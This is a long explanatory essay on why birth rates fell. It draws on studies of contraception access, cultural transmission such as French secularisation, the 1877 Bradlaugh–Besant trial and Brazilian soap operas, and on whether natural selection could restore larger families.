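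Birth rates followed the same pattern. The gap between states with bans and states without them was stable until 1957, when the drug later approved as the pill first went on sale. By 1965 the gap had grown by about 8 births per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44, and after that it narrowed. Slower changes in attitudes in the states with bans could explain this only if they had kept births higher while the bans mattered and then stopped doing so. Bailey estimates that without the bans, births to married women in 1965 would have been 8 per cent lower in those states and 4 per cent lower in the whole country.

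The share of the national decline due to the pill is much less certain. The demographer Charles Westoff credited better birth control with the entire fall in births within marriage during the 1960s, whereas Gary Becker thought the pill was probably not a major cause. Bailey made a rough estimate by splitting married women's births into planned births and contraceptive failures:

births = share trying to conceive × 0.85 + share fertile but not trying × failure rate

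The 0.85 is the chance that a woman who is trying to conceive will do so within a year. Births in 1956, at 163 per 1,000 married women, imply a failure rate of 17.7 per cent a year. By 1966 births had fallen to 131. If the failure rate had not changed, births would still have fallen to 144, because the share of women trying to conceive fell from 5.6 to 2.9 per cent and because of other changes. On this estimate, more reliable contraception accounts for the remaining 13 of the 32 fewer births, or about 40 per cent.

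Crediting the pill with all 13 assumes that couples did not get better at using other methods. But the pill may have encouraged some women to put off trying for a child, which the calculation counts as a change in what they wanted. Much of the effect may also have been to delay births, because the gap between the states was largest among women aged 20 to 24, who had many years left to have children.

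Subsidised clinics seem to have had a more lasting effect. Between 1964 and 1973, more than 650 federally funded family planning programmes opened or expanded. Bailey and Hershbein report that birth rates in counties with these programmes fell by about 2 per cent within five years of the programmes' start and were still almost as low up to 15 years after it. If only poor women used the clinics, their births must have fallen by 20 to 30 per cent.

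### Free contraception in Burkina Faso

In Burkina Faso, women had access to contraception but often said they could not afford it. Dupas, Jayachandran and colleagues (2024), in *The Negligible Effect of Free Contraception on Fertility*, tested whether making it free would reduce births. They surveyed 14,545 married women aged 17 to 35 in 499 villages. A lottery assigned half of the local health centres to accept vouchers for free contraception for three years, and the other half to accept vouchers for a 10 per cent discount.

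There were good reasons to expect an effect. An implant cost about $5 to insert, and half of the rural population lived on $250 a year or less. At the start, 41 per cent of the women said they would not be able to afford contraception. Almost 40 per cent did not want to become pregnant soon but were not using a modern method, which family planners call an "unmet need".

In the discount group, 62 per cent of women gave birth during the three years. The share was 1.7 percentage points lower in the group with free contraception, with a margin of error from 4.1 points lower to 0.7 points higher. Even a reduction of 4.1 points every three years would mean only about 0.4 fewer births per woman over thirty years. Free vouchers did not raise the share of women using contraception, and mostly paid for contraception that women would have used anyway.

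Dupas and colleagues also tested whether mistaken beliefs were keeping families large. People thought about 20 per cent of local children died before age five, when the true figure was about 10 per cent. The researchers told some households the true figure, and organised debates or showed a film about family size in some villages. None of this reduced births, with or without free contraception.

The simplest explanation is that 92 per cent of these women wanted another child when the trial began. But the trial tested the effect of price, since women in both groups could already get contraceptives at their local clinic. It also did not enrol women over 35, who were probably more likely to already have all the children they wanted.

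### Why the results differ

The table compares the studies in Matlab and Burkina Faso with three smaller African studies. Dupas and colleagues summarise the ones in Malawi and Ethiopia, and *Contraceptive Access and Fertility* reports the one in Zambia.

| | What women received | Effect on births |
|---|---|---|
| Matlab, 1975 | free pills and condoms at the door | no reduction |
| Matlab, from 1977 | regular visits, a choice of methods, help with side effects | 0.5 to 0.7 fewer per woman over a lifetime |
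| Malawi | better access and counselling, for women who had recently given birth | birth rate of 5% instead of 9% over two years |
| Ethiopia | contraceptives on credit | no significant change |
| Lusaka, Zambia | free vouchers for long-acting methods | no reduction, although more women used contraception |
| Burkina Faso | free contraception at clinics | no detectable change |

The two Matlab projects began only two years apart, so differences in how many children women wanted can hardly explain why only the second reduced births. Differences in the services are a better explanation. Most of the additional users in the second project chose injections, which the first did not offer, and they could get help if a method made them ill. The Malawi programme also included counselling. Advice and support may have helped women use contraception for longer, or persuaded some to want fewer births,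 but these studies cannot distinguish between those effects.

A media campaign in Burkina Faso is further evidence that persuasion can matter more than price. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Increasing Demand for Modern Contraception in Burkina Faso with a Mass Media Campaign* (2021) reports that the campaign increased contraceptive use, and estimates that a national version would add 225,000 users at $7.70 each. But more users do not always mean fewer births, as in the Zambian trial. Some users may have switched from another method, and others may only be postponing a child.

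The studies also covered different periods. The Malawi study lasted two years, so the women may have delayed their next child without having fewer children overall. In Matlab, researchers could count lifetime births, and the difference was less than half the gap in 1980 fertility rates.

### Speed, timing and the final level

Modern contraception can speed up a decline in fertility where many people already want fewer children than they are having. That was true of the United States in the 1960s, but much less so of rural Burkina Faso. Contraception can also change when women have children, even if they end up having nearly as many.

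It is harder to show that modern contraception lowered the level where fertility eventually settled, because some populations reached very low fertility without it. Swedish fertility was already well below replacement in the mid-1930s. American women born in the early twentieth century had only slightly more children on average than recent generations, who have had about two.

Women did come to share those births more evenly. Among American women born around 1910 who married, 23 per cent never had a child, while others still had large families. Of the women who reached childbearing age after 1960, 35 per cent had exactly two children, compared with 22 per cent of the previous generation. Bailey and Hershbein note that the Michael and Willis model predicts this narrower spread when contraception improves, because more couples have the number of children they want. A growing preference for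 two children could have had the same effect, but couples with unreliable methods would have found it harder to stop at exactly two.

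## Did small families spread by imitation?

Imitation helps explain where births fell first and how the decline spread, but it is a weaker explanation for why couples wanted fewer children. Along Belgium's language border, French-speaking villages began having smaller families about twenty years before Dutch-speaking villages with similar economies. After an 1877 London trial over a birth-control book, births fell more among Canadians of British origin than among others in the same counties. France's early decline began as the Catholic Church was losing influence. In all three cases, couples may already have had economic reasons to want fewer children.

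### Learning from parents and from others

People learn some habits and values from their parents, which researchers call vertical transmission. They learn others from people outside the family, such as friends, teachers and public figures, which is called horizontal transmission. Parents with small families have fewer children to teach, so if people learned family size only from their parents, small families would become less common with every generation, much as a gene for low fertility would.

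A simple model shows how much copying it takes to make up for that loss. Suppose small-family parents raise w children and large-family parents raise W. Children from small families keep their parents' habit. Children from large families adopt the small-family habit with probability b × p, where p is the share of adults who have it and b measures how strongly people copy it. In the next generation the share is

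next p = (p × w + (1 − p) × W × b × p) / (p × w + (1 − p) × W)

The bottom of the fraction counts all the children, and the top counts those who will go on to have small families. While the habit is rare, nearly all children come from large families, so

next p ≈ p × (w/W + b)

The share grows only if b exceeds 1 − w/W. If small families have two children and large ones have four, b must exceed one half. With no copying, the share roughly halves each generation, from 8 per cent of adults to 4 and then to 2. The threshold stays the same however common the habit becomes, so in this model a habit whose b exceeds it eventually reaches everyone.

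The table uses two children against four.

| Strength of copying (b) | Change in a rare habit each generation | Generations from 1% of adults to a majority |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | halves | never |
| 0.5 | none | never |
| 0.8 | grows by 30% | 16 |
| 1 | grows by 50% | 11 |
| 3 | multiplies by 3.5 | 4 |

If b is 1, young people copy small families in proportion to how many they see around them, and the decline in fertility would take eleven generations, or about 300 years. The declines that began between 1870 and 1900 took about 90 years, so this kind of copying is far too slow to explain them. Either people with small families had influence out of proportion to their numbers, or couples changed their minds partway through having children, or something else pushed many couples in the same direction at once.

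Both w and W should count only children who grow up. If large families have six births and lose half the children, while small families have three births and lose a third, large families raise three children and small families raise two. The threshold then falls to one third. A small-family habit therefore needed less copying in places where large families lost a much larger share of their children than small families did.

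### Why people might copy small families

In the 1980s Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, two founders of the study of cultural evolution, suggested why small families might have disproportionate influence. People can't test every habit for themselves, so they copy those who seem successful, often without knowing which habits led to the success. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* (Colleran 2016) explains how this could reduce births. Most people can become parents, but prestigious positions, such as running a company, are scarce, and people who put their careers ahead of having children are more likely to win them. Many others then see how these people live. Teachers, for example, pass on the value of education to many children who are not their own.

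The weakness of this theory is that high-status people must have small families before anyone can copy them. Colleran notes that most models of this kind assume that they do without explaining why. In England before about 1780, copying the rich would have favoured large families. Even where the elite had small families, people did not always copy them, as the long delay among Italy's Catholics shows.

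Schooling might increase copying by exposing children to more people outside the family. Ihara and Feldman modelled a population in which parents pass on a slight preference for education, and better-educated communities learn more from teachers and other outsiders. In the model, a small-family habit spreads faster than it would through parents alone. Borenstein and colleagues extended the model to several groups in contact. Groups with little schooling could pick up the habit from better-educated neighbours, so their births fell at a lower level of education than they would have in isolation. If this happened between countries, later declines should have begun at lower levels of development. Income figures fit this prediction only loosely, because typical income at the start of a decline hardly changed until 1990.

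A woman's children add to her relatives' inclusive fitness, so the psychologist Lesley Newson and her colleagues propose that people encourage relatives to have children slightly more than they encourage others. In a village where most conversations are with relatives, even a weak bias can keep families large. When people move away for school or work, they hear less of this encouragement and in turn pass on a weaker expectation of having children. The norm can therefore change without anyone arguing for small families.

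But relatives do not always encourage births. Colleran notes that their measured effect on fertility varies greatly between populations. The hypothesis also fits rural France poorly, because births there fell while most couples still lived in villages, presumably with many relatives nearby.

### Why France was first

The Church condemned withdrawal, and Blanc argues that births fell early in France because couples stopped deferring to it on such matters.

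Wills from Provence, collected by the historian Michel Vovelle, show how religious attitudes changed. In the 1690s, 13 per cent of wills opened in secular language, without the usual appeals to Christ, the Virgin Mary and the saints. By the eve of the Revolution, more than 80 per cent did. Notaries drew up the wills, so the wording may partly reflect their changing habits. But people also stopped paying for perpetual masses for their souls, which is harder to explain by notaries' habits. Secular wording began to spread in the 1730s, about a generation before births began to fall.

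The revolutionary government demanded that priests swear an oath of loyalty to the new secular state, and Blanc compared départements by the share who refused in 1791. Priests were more likely to refuse where local people were more devout. For each additional 10 percentage points of priests who refused, a département reached low marital fertility about ten years later. The census data behind this comparison begin only in 1831, so they are better evidence of how the decline spread than of how it started.

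The family trees go further back. Among nearly 12,000 people who had children after 1760, those born where every priest refused the oath had about one more child than those born where none did. This gap is about as large as the whole fall in French fertility in the late eighteenth century. Blanc finds no clear difference between the two kinds of district before 1760, although the estimate is imprecise.

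Districts could also differ in land, wages or local government. To allow for this, Blanc studied about 1,400 people whose parents had moved from elsewhere, comparing those born in the same district. People whose parents came from the most devout districts had about 0.75 more children than those whose parents came from the least devout. They faced the same local conditions, so their parents had probably passed on different values. The margin of error is wide, but this is better evidence that culture affected family size than a comparison between districts.

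Priests took the oath some thirty years after births began to fall, so couples already using withdrawal may have drifted away from a Church that condemned it. The wills are better evidence that the Church lost influence first, but the most detailed ones come from a single region. Historians have found similar changes around Paris, Lyon and Grenoble, and much less sign of them in Brittany, where births fell late.

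Blanc does not settle why the French turned away from the Church, but suggests they were reacting against its religious monopoly and close ties to the monarchy. Perrin (2021), in *On the Origins of the Demographic Transition Rethinking the European Marriage Pattern*, looks for the origins of the fertility decline in earlier changes in how the French married.

Secularisation does not explain why couples wanted fewer children once they felt free to limit births. Scarce land may have been one reason. The link between secularisation and early fertility decline was about twice as strong in départements with population density well above average, where land was probably scarcer.

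### Across Europe by language

If other Europeans learned from France to have small families, births should have fallen earlier among people who had more contact with the French. In *Fertility and Modernity*, Spolaore and Wacziarg (2021) tested this in 771 regions of 25 countries, using the Princeton project's dates. They measured how far each region's traditional language or dialect was from French by counting the branches between them on the family tree of languages. The scale runs from 0 to 10, with Italian at 6.

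Within the same country, the fertility decline came about 2.2 years later for each extra step of linguistic distance from French, or 22 years later over the full scale. The link remained after accounting for geography, literacy, urbanisation, population density and distance from coalfields. Distance from English mattered much less, with estimates between zero and two years per step. If births had fallen mainly because industry was spreading from England, distance from English should have mattered more.

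The clearest examples are neighbouring or similar places with different languages.

| | Traditional language | Literacy in 1880 | Start of the decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liège, Belgium | French | 59% | 1875 |
| Bruges, Belgium | Dutch | 61% | 1905 |
| Barcelona, Spain | Catalan, related to French | 43% | 1865 |
| Bilbao, Spain | Basque, unrelated to French | 46% | 1925 |

The Belgian demographer Ron Lesthaeghe matched 70 French-speaking villages with nearby Dutch-speaking villages that had similar economies. Births fell first in the French-speaking village in 62 of the 70 pairs. The two groups lived side by side but seldom married each other.

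Spolaore and Wacziarg also found that language mattered only for a time. In 1841 almost no region outside France had begun its fertility decline. Linguistic distance from French mattered most around 1890, and by 1941 it no longer made a difference. We would expect this pattern if language slowed the spread of a new habit. A lasting preference for large families among people far from France would not have disappeared so quickly.

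Similarly, among 37 European populations, those genetically closer to the French generally began the fertility decline earlier. Populations that separated recently tend to have similar languages and customs, so genetic distance is another rough measure of how easily habits could pass between them. The correlation therefore does not show that genes caused the decline.

Language probably mattered mainly because it affected how much contact people had with secular French ideas. Despite speaking French, French Canadians in Quebec still had very large families in the late nineteenth century, perhaps because Britain had taken over the colony before the Revolution and the Church there had kept its influence. Within France, Blanc finds that the distance between the local language and standard French no longer predicts a late fertility decline once he allows for religion and other local conditions.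 The language border in Belgium may also have been partly a religious one.

### The Bradlaugh–Besant trial

In 1877 the activists Charles Bradlaugh and Annie Besant republished *The Fruits of Philosophy*, an old American book on birth control. They wanted a trial, so they told the London police when and where they would sell it. At the trial in June, the court heard five days of arguments about whether married couples had a moral right to choose the size of their families. The jury found Bradlaugh and Besant guilty, but the two escaped prison on a technicality.

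British newspapers, which had avoided the subject, now reported it in detail. Beach and Hanlon (2021), in *Culture and the Historical Fertility Transition*, found 1,149 articles from that year mentioning Bradlaugh or Besant. They also found that the birth rate in England and Wales turned sharply downwards in 1877, in every region and in both towns and countryside. A gradual rise in the value of schooling would be unlikely to cause this decline everywhere at once.

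To separate culture from economic conditions, they looked at people of British origin living abroad beside people of other origins.

| Comparison | Difference after 1877, in yearly births per 1,000 women |
|---|---|
| Canadian counties with only British-origin people, against counties with only French-origin people | 16 to 18 fewer |
| British-origin women, against other women in the same Canadian county | 5 fewer |
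| Married American women with British parents, against those with other European parents | 2.5 to 3.1 fewer |

The comparison within Canadian counties is the most useful, because the women lived in the same places and Beach and Hanlon also allowed for age and household occupation. They found a difference of about 4 per cent. In South Africa, births also fell more where a larger share of the white population was British, though this result depends more on the method.

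Beach and Hanlon found no reports of the trial in Quebec's French-language newspapers in the late 1870s, although the same papers covered Bradlaugh in the 1880s, when he refused to take the parliamentary oath. French Canadians would therefore have found little about the trial in these papers.

The simultaneous fall among British populations does not prove that the trial caused it. Beach and Hanlon tested this more directly by comparing districts in England and Wales that gained a local newspaper in the three years before the trial ended and districts that gained one in the three years after. These 98 districts were similar in most ways, but the first group had an extra newspaper to report the trial. Each new newspaper in that group reduced births by a further 2.7 per 1,000 women, or roughly 2 per cent, over the next five years. Birth rates in the two groups had followed similar paths beforehand,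 and the gap seems to have narrowed later, as expected if the ideas also reached the second group.

A 2 per cent difference is too small to explain the British decline by itself. The trial may have had a larger effect, because every district heard about it, but the comparison cannot show how much larger. The trial also cannot have caused any fall in births during 1877, because babies conceived after the first hearing, in April of that year, were not born until early 1878.

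If the trial reduced births, it probably did so more by changing what people thought acceptable than by teaching them new methods. The newspapers did not describe contraception, and although pamphlets sold during and after the trial did, withdrawal was already widely known.

### Soap operas and educated neighbours

Brazilian television offers a later test, in a country where births were already falling. The Globo network produced most of the country's soap operas, which showed families much smaller than real ones. Globo's signal reached different areas in different years. *Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2012) used census data from 1970 to 1991 to compare births before and after the signal arrived.

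Women in areas with the signal had fewer children and were about 5 per cent less likely to give birth in a given year. The effect was strongest among poorer women and those in the middle or later part of their childbearing years, which suggests that women stopped having children earlier. The names parents chose for their children also suggested that the influence came from the soap operas rather than television in general.

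This is good evidence of horizontal transmission, since the characters were neither relatives nor neighbours. But births per woman in Brazil roughly halved over those two decades. Even if every woman had lived in an area with the signal, an effect of 5 per cent would account for only about a tenth of that fall.

Copying between neighbours is harder to measure, because neighbours also share jobs, schools and prices. In *Community-level education accelerates the cultural evolution of fertility decline* (2014), Colleran and four colleagues studied 22 communities in rural Poland where families were still relatively large. Women with little schooling had fewer children than expected if they lived among better-educated neighbours. These women also had better-educated friends and relatives. A community's average education influenced family size more than a woman's own education did.

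That is what the models of schooling and imitation predict. But the researchers did not assign women to communities at random, and they may have missed something, such as better jobs nearby, that both attracted educated people and made children expensive. Studies elsewhere have had mixed results. In Bangladesh, Mary Shenk and colleagues tested economic and cultural explanations against a single set of data on women, and the economic ones fitted better.

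### Did culture only carry news of changed costs?

Even clear evidence of copying may not show that culture was the cause. Suppose schooling starts to lead to better-paid jobs, and a few families respond by having two children and educating both. Their neighbours see those children get good jobs and have small families too. The habit has spread by imitation, but the higher return to schooling explains why it was worth copying. Colleran points out that copying successful people and judging costs for oneself often predict the same behaviour.

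The best way to separate the effects of culture and costs is to compare people who face the same costs but belong to different cultures. The Belgian villages, the Canadian counties and the French migrants' children all come close to this, and in each case births differed between the cultural groups. Culture therefore had its own effect on when couples began to have fewer children, sometimes shifting it by decades.

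But a new norm may have little effect where people still want large families, which may be why the debates and film in Burkina Faso did not reduce births. The stronger effect of secularisation in crowded parts of France also suggests this.

Spolaore and Wacziarg combine the two explanations in a single model. Couples who limit their families face social disapproval as well as the ordinary costs and benefits of children. The number of births they choose is

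births = (value of children + disapproval of limiting births) / cost of children

up to the biological maximum. In this made-up example, the maximum is seven births and the value of children is 6.

| Cost of children | Disapproval | Result of the formula | Actual births |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6 | 15 | 7 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 7.5 | 7 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

If only the cost of raising children rises, couples still have seven because disapproval stops them from limiting births. They also have seven if only the disapproval disappears, because they want that many. When both change, births fall to four. The fall can't be divided into a cultural share and an economic share, because neither change alone would have reduced births. A trial or a decline in religious belief could have a sudden effect if costs had been rising for years.

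This model fits the evidence better than either explanation alone, but it is hard to refute. If births do not fall when costs rise, a researcher can always attribute that to disapproval. The model is therefore useful only with an independent measure of norms, such as the priests' oath. Spolaore and Wacziarg cite a study by David de la Croix and Faustine Perrin in which a simple economic model explained 38 per cent of the variation in births across nineteenth-century French counties and over time. The rest cannot all be attributed to culture, because some of it may reflect costs that nobody recorded.

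### Is low fertility a sign of cultural drift?

The economist Robin Hanson argues that falling fertility is the clearest sign that modern culture has become maladaptive, because healthy species do not shrink in times of plenty, peace and health. In his account, the world used to have many small cultures, and those with harmful habits tended to die out or lose ground to their neighbours. Today's cultures are fewer and more alike, and they change quickly but seldom collapse. Harmful habits can therefore build up unchecked, a process he calls cultural drift.

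Hanson is right that a habit can spread while reducing the number of descendants people leave. The model of copying shows how this can happen, and among Swedish families followed over several generations, small families did have fewer descendants. But "drift" is a misleading word for this, because in biology it means random change, which should raise fertility in some countries and lower it in others. Fertility has fallen almost everywhere, which suggests a shared cause, such as rising costs or the advantage that career-minded people have in spreading their values. In Boyd and Richerson's theory, selection between ideas is strong, but it favours ideas that attract imitators over ideas that lead people to have more children.

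A habit that leaves individuals with fewer descendants could also help their group. Colleran suggests that countries with low fertility may become richer and attract migrants, and that others may copy their way of life. Researchers have barely tested this idea, and it would be hard to defend if populations began to shrink quickly.

Cultural selection for large families also continues. Old Order Anabaptists in the United States, such as the Amish, have large families and limit their contact with outsiders. The inequality from the copying model applies to them in reverse. If their families raise six children each and families in the wider society raise two, their share of the population grows as long as fewer than two-thirds of their children leave. Such a group, starting at 1 per cent of the population and keeping five of every six children, would become a majority in about 150 years if nothing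 else changed. Hanson expects something like this to happen, and fears that insular religious groups would not preserve values such as open inquiry.

Colleran describes a model by Kolk, Cownden and Enquist in which large families eventually take over if children reliably learn their parents' preferences about family size. In the model, small families persist only if new ways of life associated with them keep appearing and drawing children away from their parents' preferences. French Canadians continued to have large families for generations while living beside neighbours who had stopped. Births per woman in Quebec then fell from nearly four in 1960 to about two in 1970.

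## Did people change, or their surroundings?

Births fell because people's surroundings changed, not because people became innately more intelligent. The fall has taken less than 0.1% of the time *Homo sapiens* has existed. In some countries most of it happened within a generation, and natural selection favoured larger families at the time. But people created the new surroundings using knowledge built up over centuries, so growing collective ability may still have been a cause. Researchers disagree about whether selection will eventually bring large families back.

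### The age of the species

Fossils from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco suggest that *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, which is more than 10,000 generations at 28 years each. If French births began their lasting fall in the 1760s, the general fall in births started about 260 years ago, or about nine generations.

| | Years ago | Share of 300,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens* appears | 300,000 | 100% |
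| Skulls show a fully modern brain shape | at least 35,000 | 12% |
| Farming begins | 12,000 | 4% |
| Writing begins | 5,000 | 1.7% |
| Births begin to fall in France | 260 | 0.09% |

People with brains like ours had high birth rates for tens of thousands of years, which suggests that individual intelligence did not trigger the later decline. The dates alone can't prove this, because inborn intelligence might have risen slowly and crossed some threshold only in the eighteenth century.

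If so, populations that had lived apart for a long time should have crossed the threshold at very different dates. The ancestors of today's Nigerians, Swedes and Japanese separated tens of thousands of years ago, yet births began to fall in almost every country within the same 250 years, and in most within about 120.

People who score higher on aptitude tests do not reliably have smaller families either. Vining found that Americans with higher scores had fewer children, but Swedish men with the highest scores had slightly more children than average. Average intelligence test scores rose in many countries during the twentieth century, but that was too late to explain the French decline in fertility. The rise was also too fast to be genetic. Better schooling, food and health probably caused it, so it was itself a result of changed surroundings.

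### Selection was pushing the other way

Biologists use the breeder's equation to predict how quickly selection will change a trait. For family size, it is

change per generation = heritability × variance in family size / mean family size

Heritability is the share of a trait's variation, within one population and setting, that is due to genetic differences. Variance measures how much families differ in size.

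Suppose couples have two children on average, with a variance of 2. Large families contribute more children to the next generation, so the average child grows up in a family with three children, one more than the average couple has. If heritability is 0.2, children inherit a fifth of that difference through their genes. Fertility then rises from 2 to 2.2 in a generation if nothing else changes.

Variance in family size is never negative, so selection pushes family size upwards as long as children from large families have at least as many children as others. The observed change was in the opposite direction and much larger. Prospect's *Too few people?* notes that births per woman in Thailand fell from more than six in the early 1960s to fewer than two in the early 1990s. Selection might have added a fraction of a birth per woman over that period, which is roughly one generation.

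Selection can favour somewhat smaller families when children in very large ones fare badly, as Galor and Klemp argue for colonial Quebec. But the couples favoured there had only 0.3 fewer children, a tiny difference compared with the fall in Thailand's fertility.

Women in Europe and the United States also had their first child later and later in the second half of the twentieth century. Yet selection strongly favours women who start having children early, as *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* notes.

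Changed surroundings also affected how much genes influenced fertility. *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2018) describes a study of Danish twins in which the heritability of women's fertility was near zero before the transition and reached 0.4 to 0.5 during it. A likely reason is that inherited differences in how much people wanted children had little effect until couples could choose how many to have.

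Vogl (2020), in *Intergenerational Associations and the Fertility Transition*, studied surveys from 40 developing countries and found that in many of them, women in the earlier generations who had more siblings had fewer children themselves. If an inherited tendency to have small families had spread, small families should instead have come mainly from families that were already small. Large families had often been the better-educated ones, and their educated daughters were among the first to have fewer children. In later generations, women from large families had more children than others.

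*Understanding Latin America's Fertility Decline* divides women by age and education and finds that most of the fall in births between 2000 and 2022 came from declines within these groups rather than from changes in the groups' relative sizes. Younger and less educated women contributed most to the fall.

The economist Gregory Clark has argued that selection changed the English before the Industrial Revolution, because the rich left more surviving children and passed on the traits that had made them rich. *Socio-economic status is a social construct with heritable components and genetic consequences* reports that richer people had more children in many other pre-industrial populations too. If the pattern was so widespread, it does not explain why births fell in France a century before they fell in England. Selection would also have to explain why births later fell much faster in countries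 such as Thailand.

### Migrants and their children

Migration comes close to the ideal test, which would be to raise people with the same ancestry in different surroundings. In the early 1950s, Jewish women in Israel born in Asia or Africa had about six births each, compared with about three for those born in Europe or America. The women from Asia and Africa had come to a country with more schooling and better health care, and by 1980 the gap had almost closed, with both groups having about three births each.

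The demographer Sylvie Dubuc found a similar change between generations in Britain. British-born women of Pakistani and Bangladeshi descent had fewer children than women who had migrated from those countries. The two groups have much the same ancestry, so most of the difference probably comes from where they grew up.

Several things complicate these comparisons. People who migrate may differ from those who stay behind, for example by being more ambitious. Many women postpone births until they have joined a husband abroad and then have several children quickly, which temporarily inflates the fertility rate of new arrivals. Births were also falling in many of the migrants' home countries, so their daughters might have had small families even if the family had stayed.

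The change is also incomplete. The economists Raquel Fernández and Alessandra Fogli found that American-born women had more children if their parents came from countries where fertility had been high. Blanc found a similar pattern among migrants' children in France. Parents pass on both values and genes, so these studies can't fully separate their effects, but neither prevented a large fall in births.

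German reunification changed people's surroundings without requiring them to move. East German births per woman fell from about 1.5 in 1990 to less than 0.8 in 1994, while West German fertility changed little. Many East Germans were only postponing children, and the rate later recovered. Even so, the fall was too fast to have come from a change in their inborn characteristics.

### Amish, Hutterites and Haredi Jews

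Some communities in rich countries still have very large families. The Amish descend mainly from Swiss and south German Protestants who began settling in Pennsylvania in the eighteenth century. Amish families average six or seven children, while women in Switzerland average about 1.3. The Amish who stayed in Europe gradually joined other churches, and their last congregation merged with the Mennonites in 1937.

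The Amish use modern medicine, so most of their children survive. But they usually leave school at about 14, work on farms or in small businesses, and limit their contact with the outside world. They have therefore avoided many of the changes that researchers blame for falling births. White American women had seven or eight births on average in 1800, and the Amish have stayed close to that number while their neighbours have had fewer children.

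About 15 per cent of Amish children leave the community, and they may be the ones who least want a large family. If those who leave would have had two fewer children than those who stay, their departure would raise average family size among the rest by 0.3 children. At a heritability of 0.2, the next generation would inherit a fifth of that increase, or 0.06 children. Over eight generations this adds up to about half a child, compared with a gap of about five children between the Amish and the Swiss.

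The Hutterites are an even better comparison because their own fertility has changed. About 400 of them founded colonies in what is now South Dakota in the 1870s, and by 1950 there were more than 8,500. Women who had finished having children by then had about ten each. Hutterites own property in common, so a couple does not bear the whole cost of another child. Few outsiders join, and members almost always marry other Hutterites.

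By the early twenty-first century, Hutterite families had only about five children, partly because women were marrying later and having their last child at a younger age. Some people had left the colonies, but if they were the ones who wanted fewer children, their departure should have raised fertility among those who stayed. The halving of births therefore strongly suggests that surroundings mattered more than ancestry.

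In Israel, strictly Orthodox Haredi women have six to seven births each, while secular Jewish women have about two. Many in both groups had great-grandparents in the same parts of Europe. But some people leave Haredi communities and others join, perhaps because they want the family life these communities encourage. Comparing women by their current religiosity therefore mixes the effect of the community with differences between the people who choose it and those who don't. Haredi fertility has also changed over time, falling by about one birth per woman in the years after Israel cut child benefits in 2003.

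In *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility*, Henneberg and Rühli (2026) accept that social and economic changes caused the fall in births, which happened too quickly to be the result of selection. But they argue that weaker selection has since allowed harmful mutations to build up, reducing people's capacity to have children. Even if they are right, this loss of capacity can explain little of today's low fertility, because women in Amish and Haredi communities still have six or more children.

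### Knowledge that no one person has

People made their surroundings, which is the main objection to contrasting the two. A Londoner in 1800 was probably no cleverer by nature than a hunter 30,000 years earlier, but lived in a society with much more knowledge. Vaccination, cheap printing and the steam engine each depended on what many earlier people had worked out, so societies may have crossed a threshold of collective capability even though individuals had not changed.

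Unified growth theory is an argument of this kind. In it, advancing technology eventually makes education so valuable that parents have fewer children in order to educate them more. This version of the threshold also fits the dates better than one based on individual intelligence, because knowledge grew enormously in the last few centuries.

France does not fit well with the idea that a country's births fall when its own technology and knowledge reach a certain level. Britain had more factories, higher wages and more literate adults than France, yet its births fell about a century later. French couples relied mainly on withdrawal, which needed no new knowledge.

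France and Britain shared many books and discoveries, so Europe as a whole may have crossed a threshold, but that doesn't explain why births fell earlier in France. Explaining that requires differences between the countries, such as the earlier decline of the Church's influence in France. The French case also counts against the broader claim that advanced knowledge was necessary, because births began to fall there while many children still died and most adults were illiterate.

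Recent declines also count against the idea that fertility falls once a country reaches a certain level of development. *Family Institutions and the Global Fertility Transition* (2025) finds that richer, better-educated countries with lower death rates tend to have fewer births. But over the past sixty years, fertility did not fall much more in the countries that made the most progress on these measures. The paper argues that marriage and inheritance customs, together with the spread of new norms, help explain the difference.

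According to *Long-term population projections* (Spears, Vyas and colleagues, 2024), India's fertility has fallen to 2.0 births per woman, although women there still start having children young and few of them do paid work. Fertility may have fallen partly because parents want to spend more on each child's education.

However, these cases are weaker evidence against a worldwide threshold. A poor country can import vaccines, school textbooks and television programmes that it could not have produced itself. A family in rural Ethiopia can therefore be affected by the world's accumulated knowledge long before Ethiopia is rich. Deaths began to fall at lower and lower incomes for much the same reason.

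The worldwide version is difficult to test, because there is only one world and its schooling, trade, medicine and cities all grew together. It correctly implies that lasting national fertility declines were rare before modern times, but so does almost any theory linking low fertility to modern life. Accumulated knowledge was probably necessary for births to fall in nearly every country, mainly because it saved children's lives and made education more valuable, but it does not explain when the decline began in each country.

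### Will selection bring large families back?

If inherited differences now affect how many children people have, selection could eventually reverse the decline. Burger and DeLong (2016), in *What if fertility decline is not permanent?*, criticise demographers for treating the decline as irreversible. They argue that selection will favour people inclined to have more children, and that a large and varied population is unlikely to prefer small families for ever. They also suggest that modern life's growing demand for resources could eventually cause fertility to rise.

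Selection may now be strengthening a different proxy motive, the conscious wish for children, because it still leads to births. The Institute for Family Studies' *Will Evolution Undo the Demographic Transition?* points out that a strong sex drive is no longer enough to produce a large family. The wish for children matters more where contraception is reliable.

Collins and Page calculated how quickly natural selection could raise fertility. They started from a United Nations model that assumed fertility in low-fertility countries would fluctuate around a long-term average, and replaced that assumption with the breeder's equation. With a heritability of 0.3 and a variance in fertility equal to the mean, the equation adds 0.3 births per woman each generation, or 0.05 every five years.

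| Projection for about 2100 | Without heritability | With heritability |
|---|---|---|
| World births per woman | 1.82 | 2.21 |
| European births per woman | 1.83 | 2.46 |
| North American births per woman | 1.85 | 2.67 |
| World population | 11.3 billion | 12.4 billion |

The results depend heavily on how much family size varies. Suppose that out of 100 women, 10 have no children, 20 have one, 50 have two and 20 have three. The mean is 1.8 and the variance is only 0.76, so the same heritability adds about 0.13 births per generation instead of 0.3. The Institute for Family Studies notes that research supports the wider spread that Collins and Page assumed, but using each country's actual family sizes would be better.

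Heritability may also change. Early in the twentieth century, the statistician Ronald Fisher found that a woman had 0.21 more children for each extra child her mother had, and from this and similar data he estimated heritability at 0.4. Collins and Page report that later estimates averaged about 0.2 and were higher in more recent periods. But *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* finds that in France, the link between how many siblings a woman had and how many children she had was half as strong among women born in the 1960s as among those born in the late 1920s. Most earlier studies of rich countries had found a stable or growing link.

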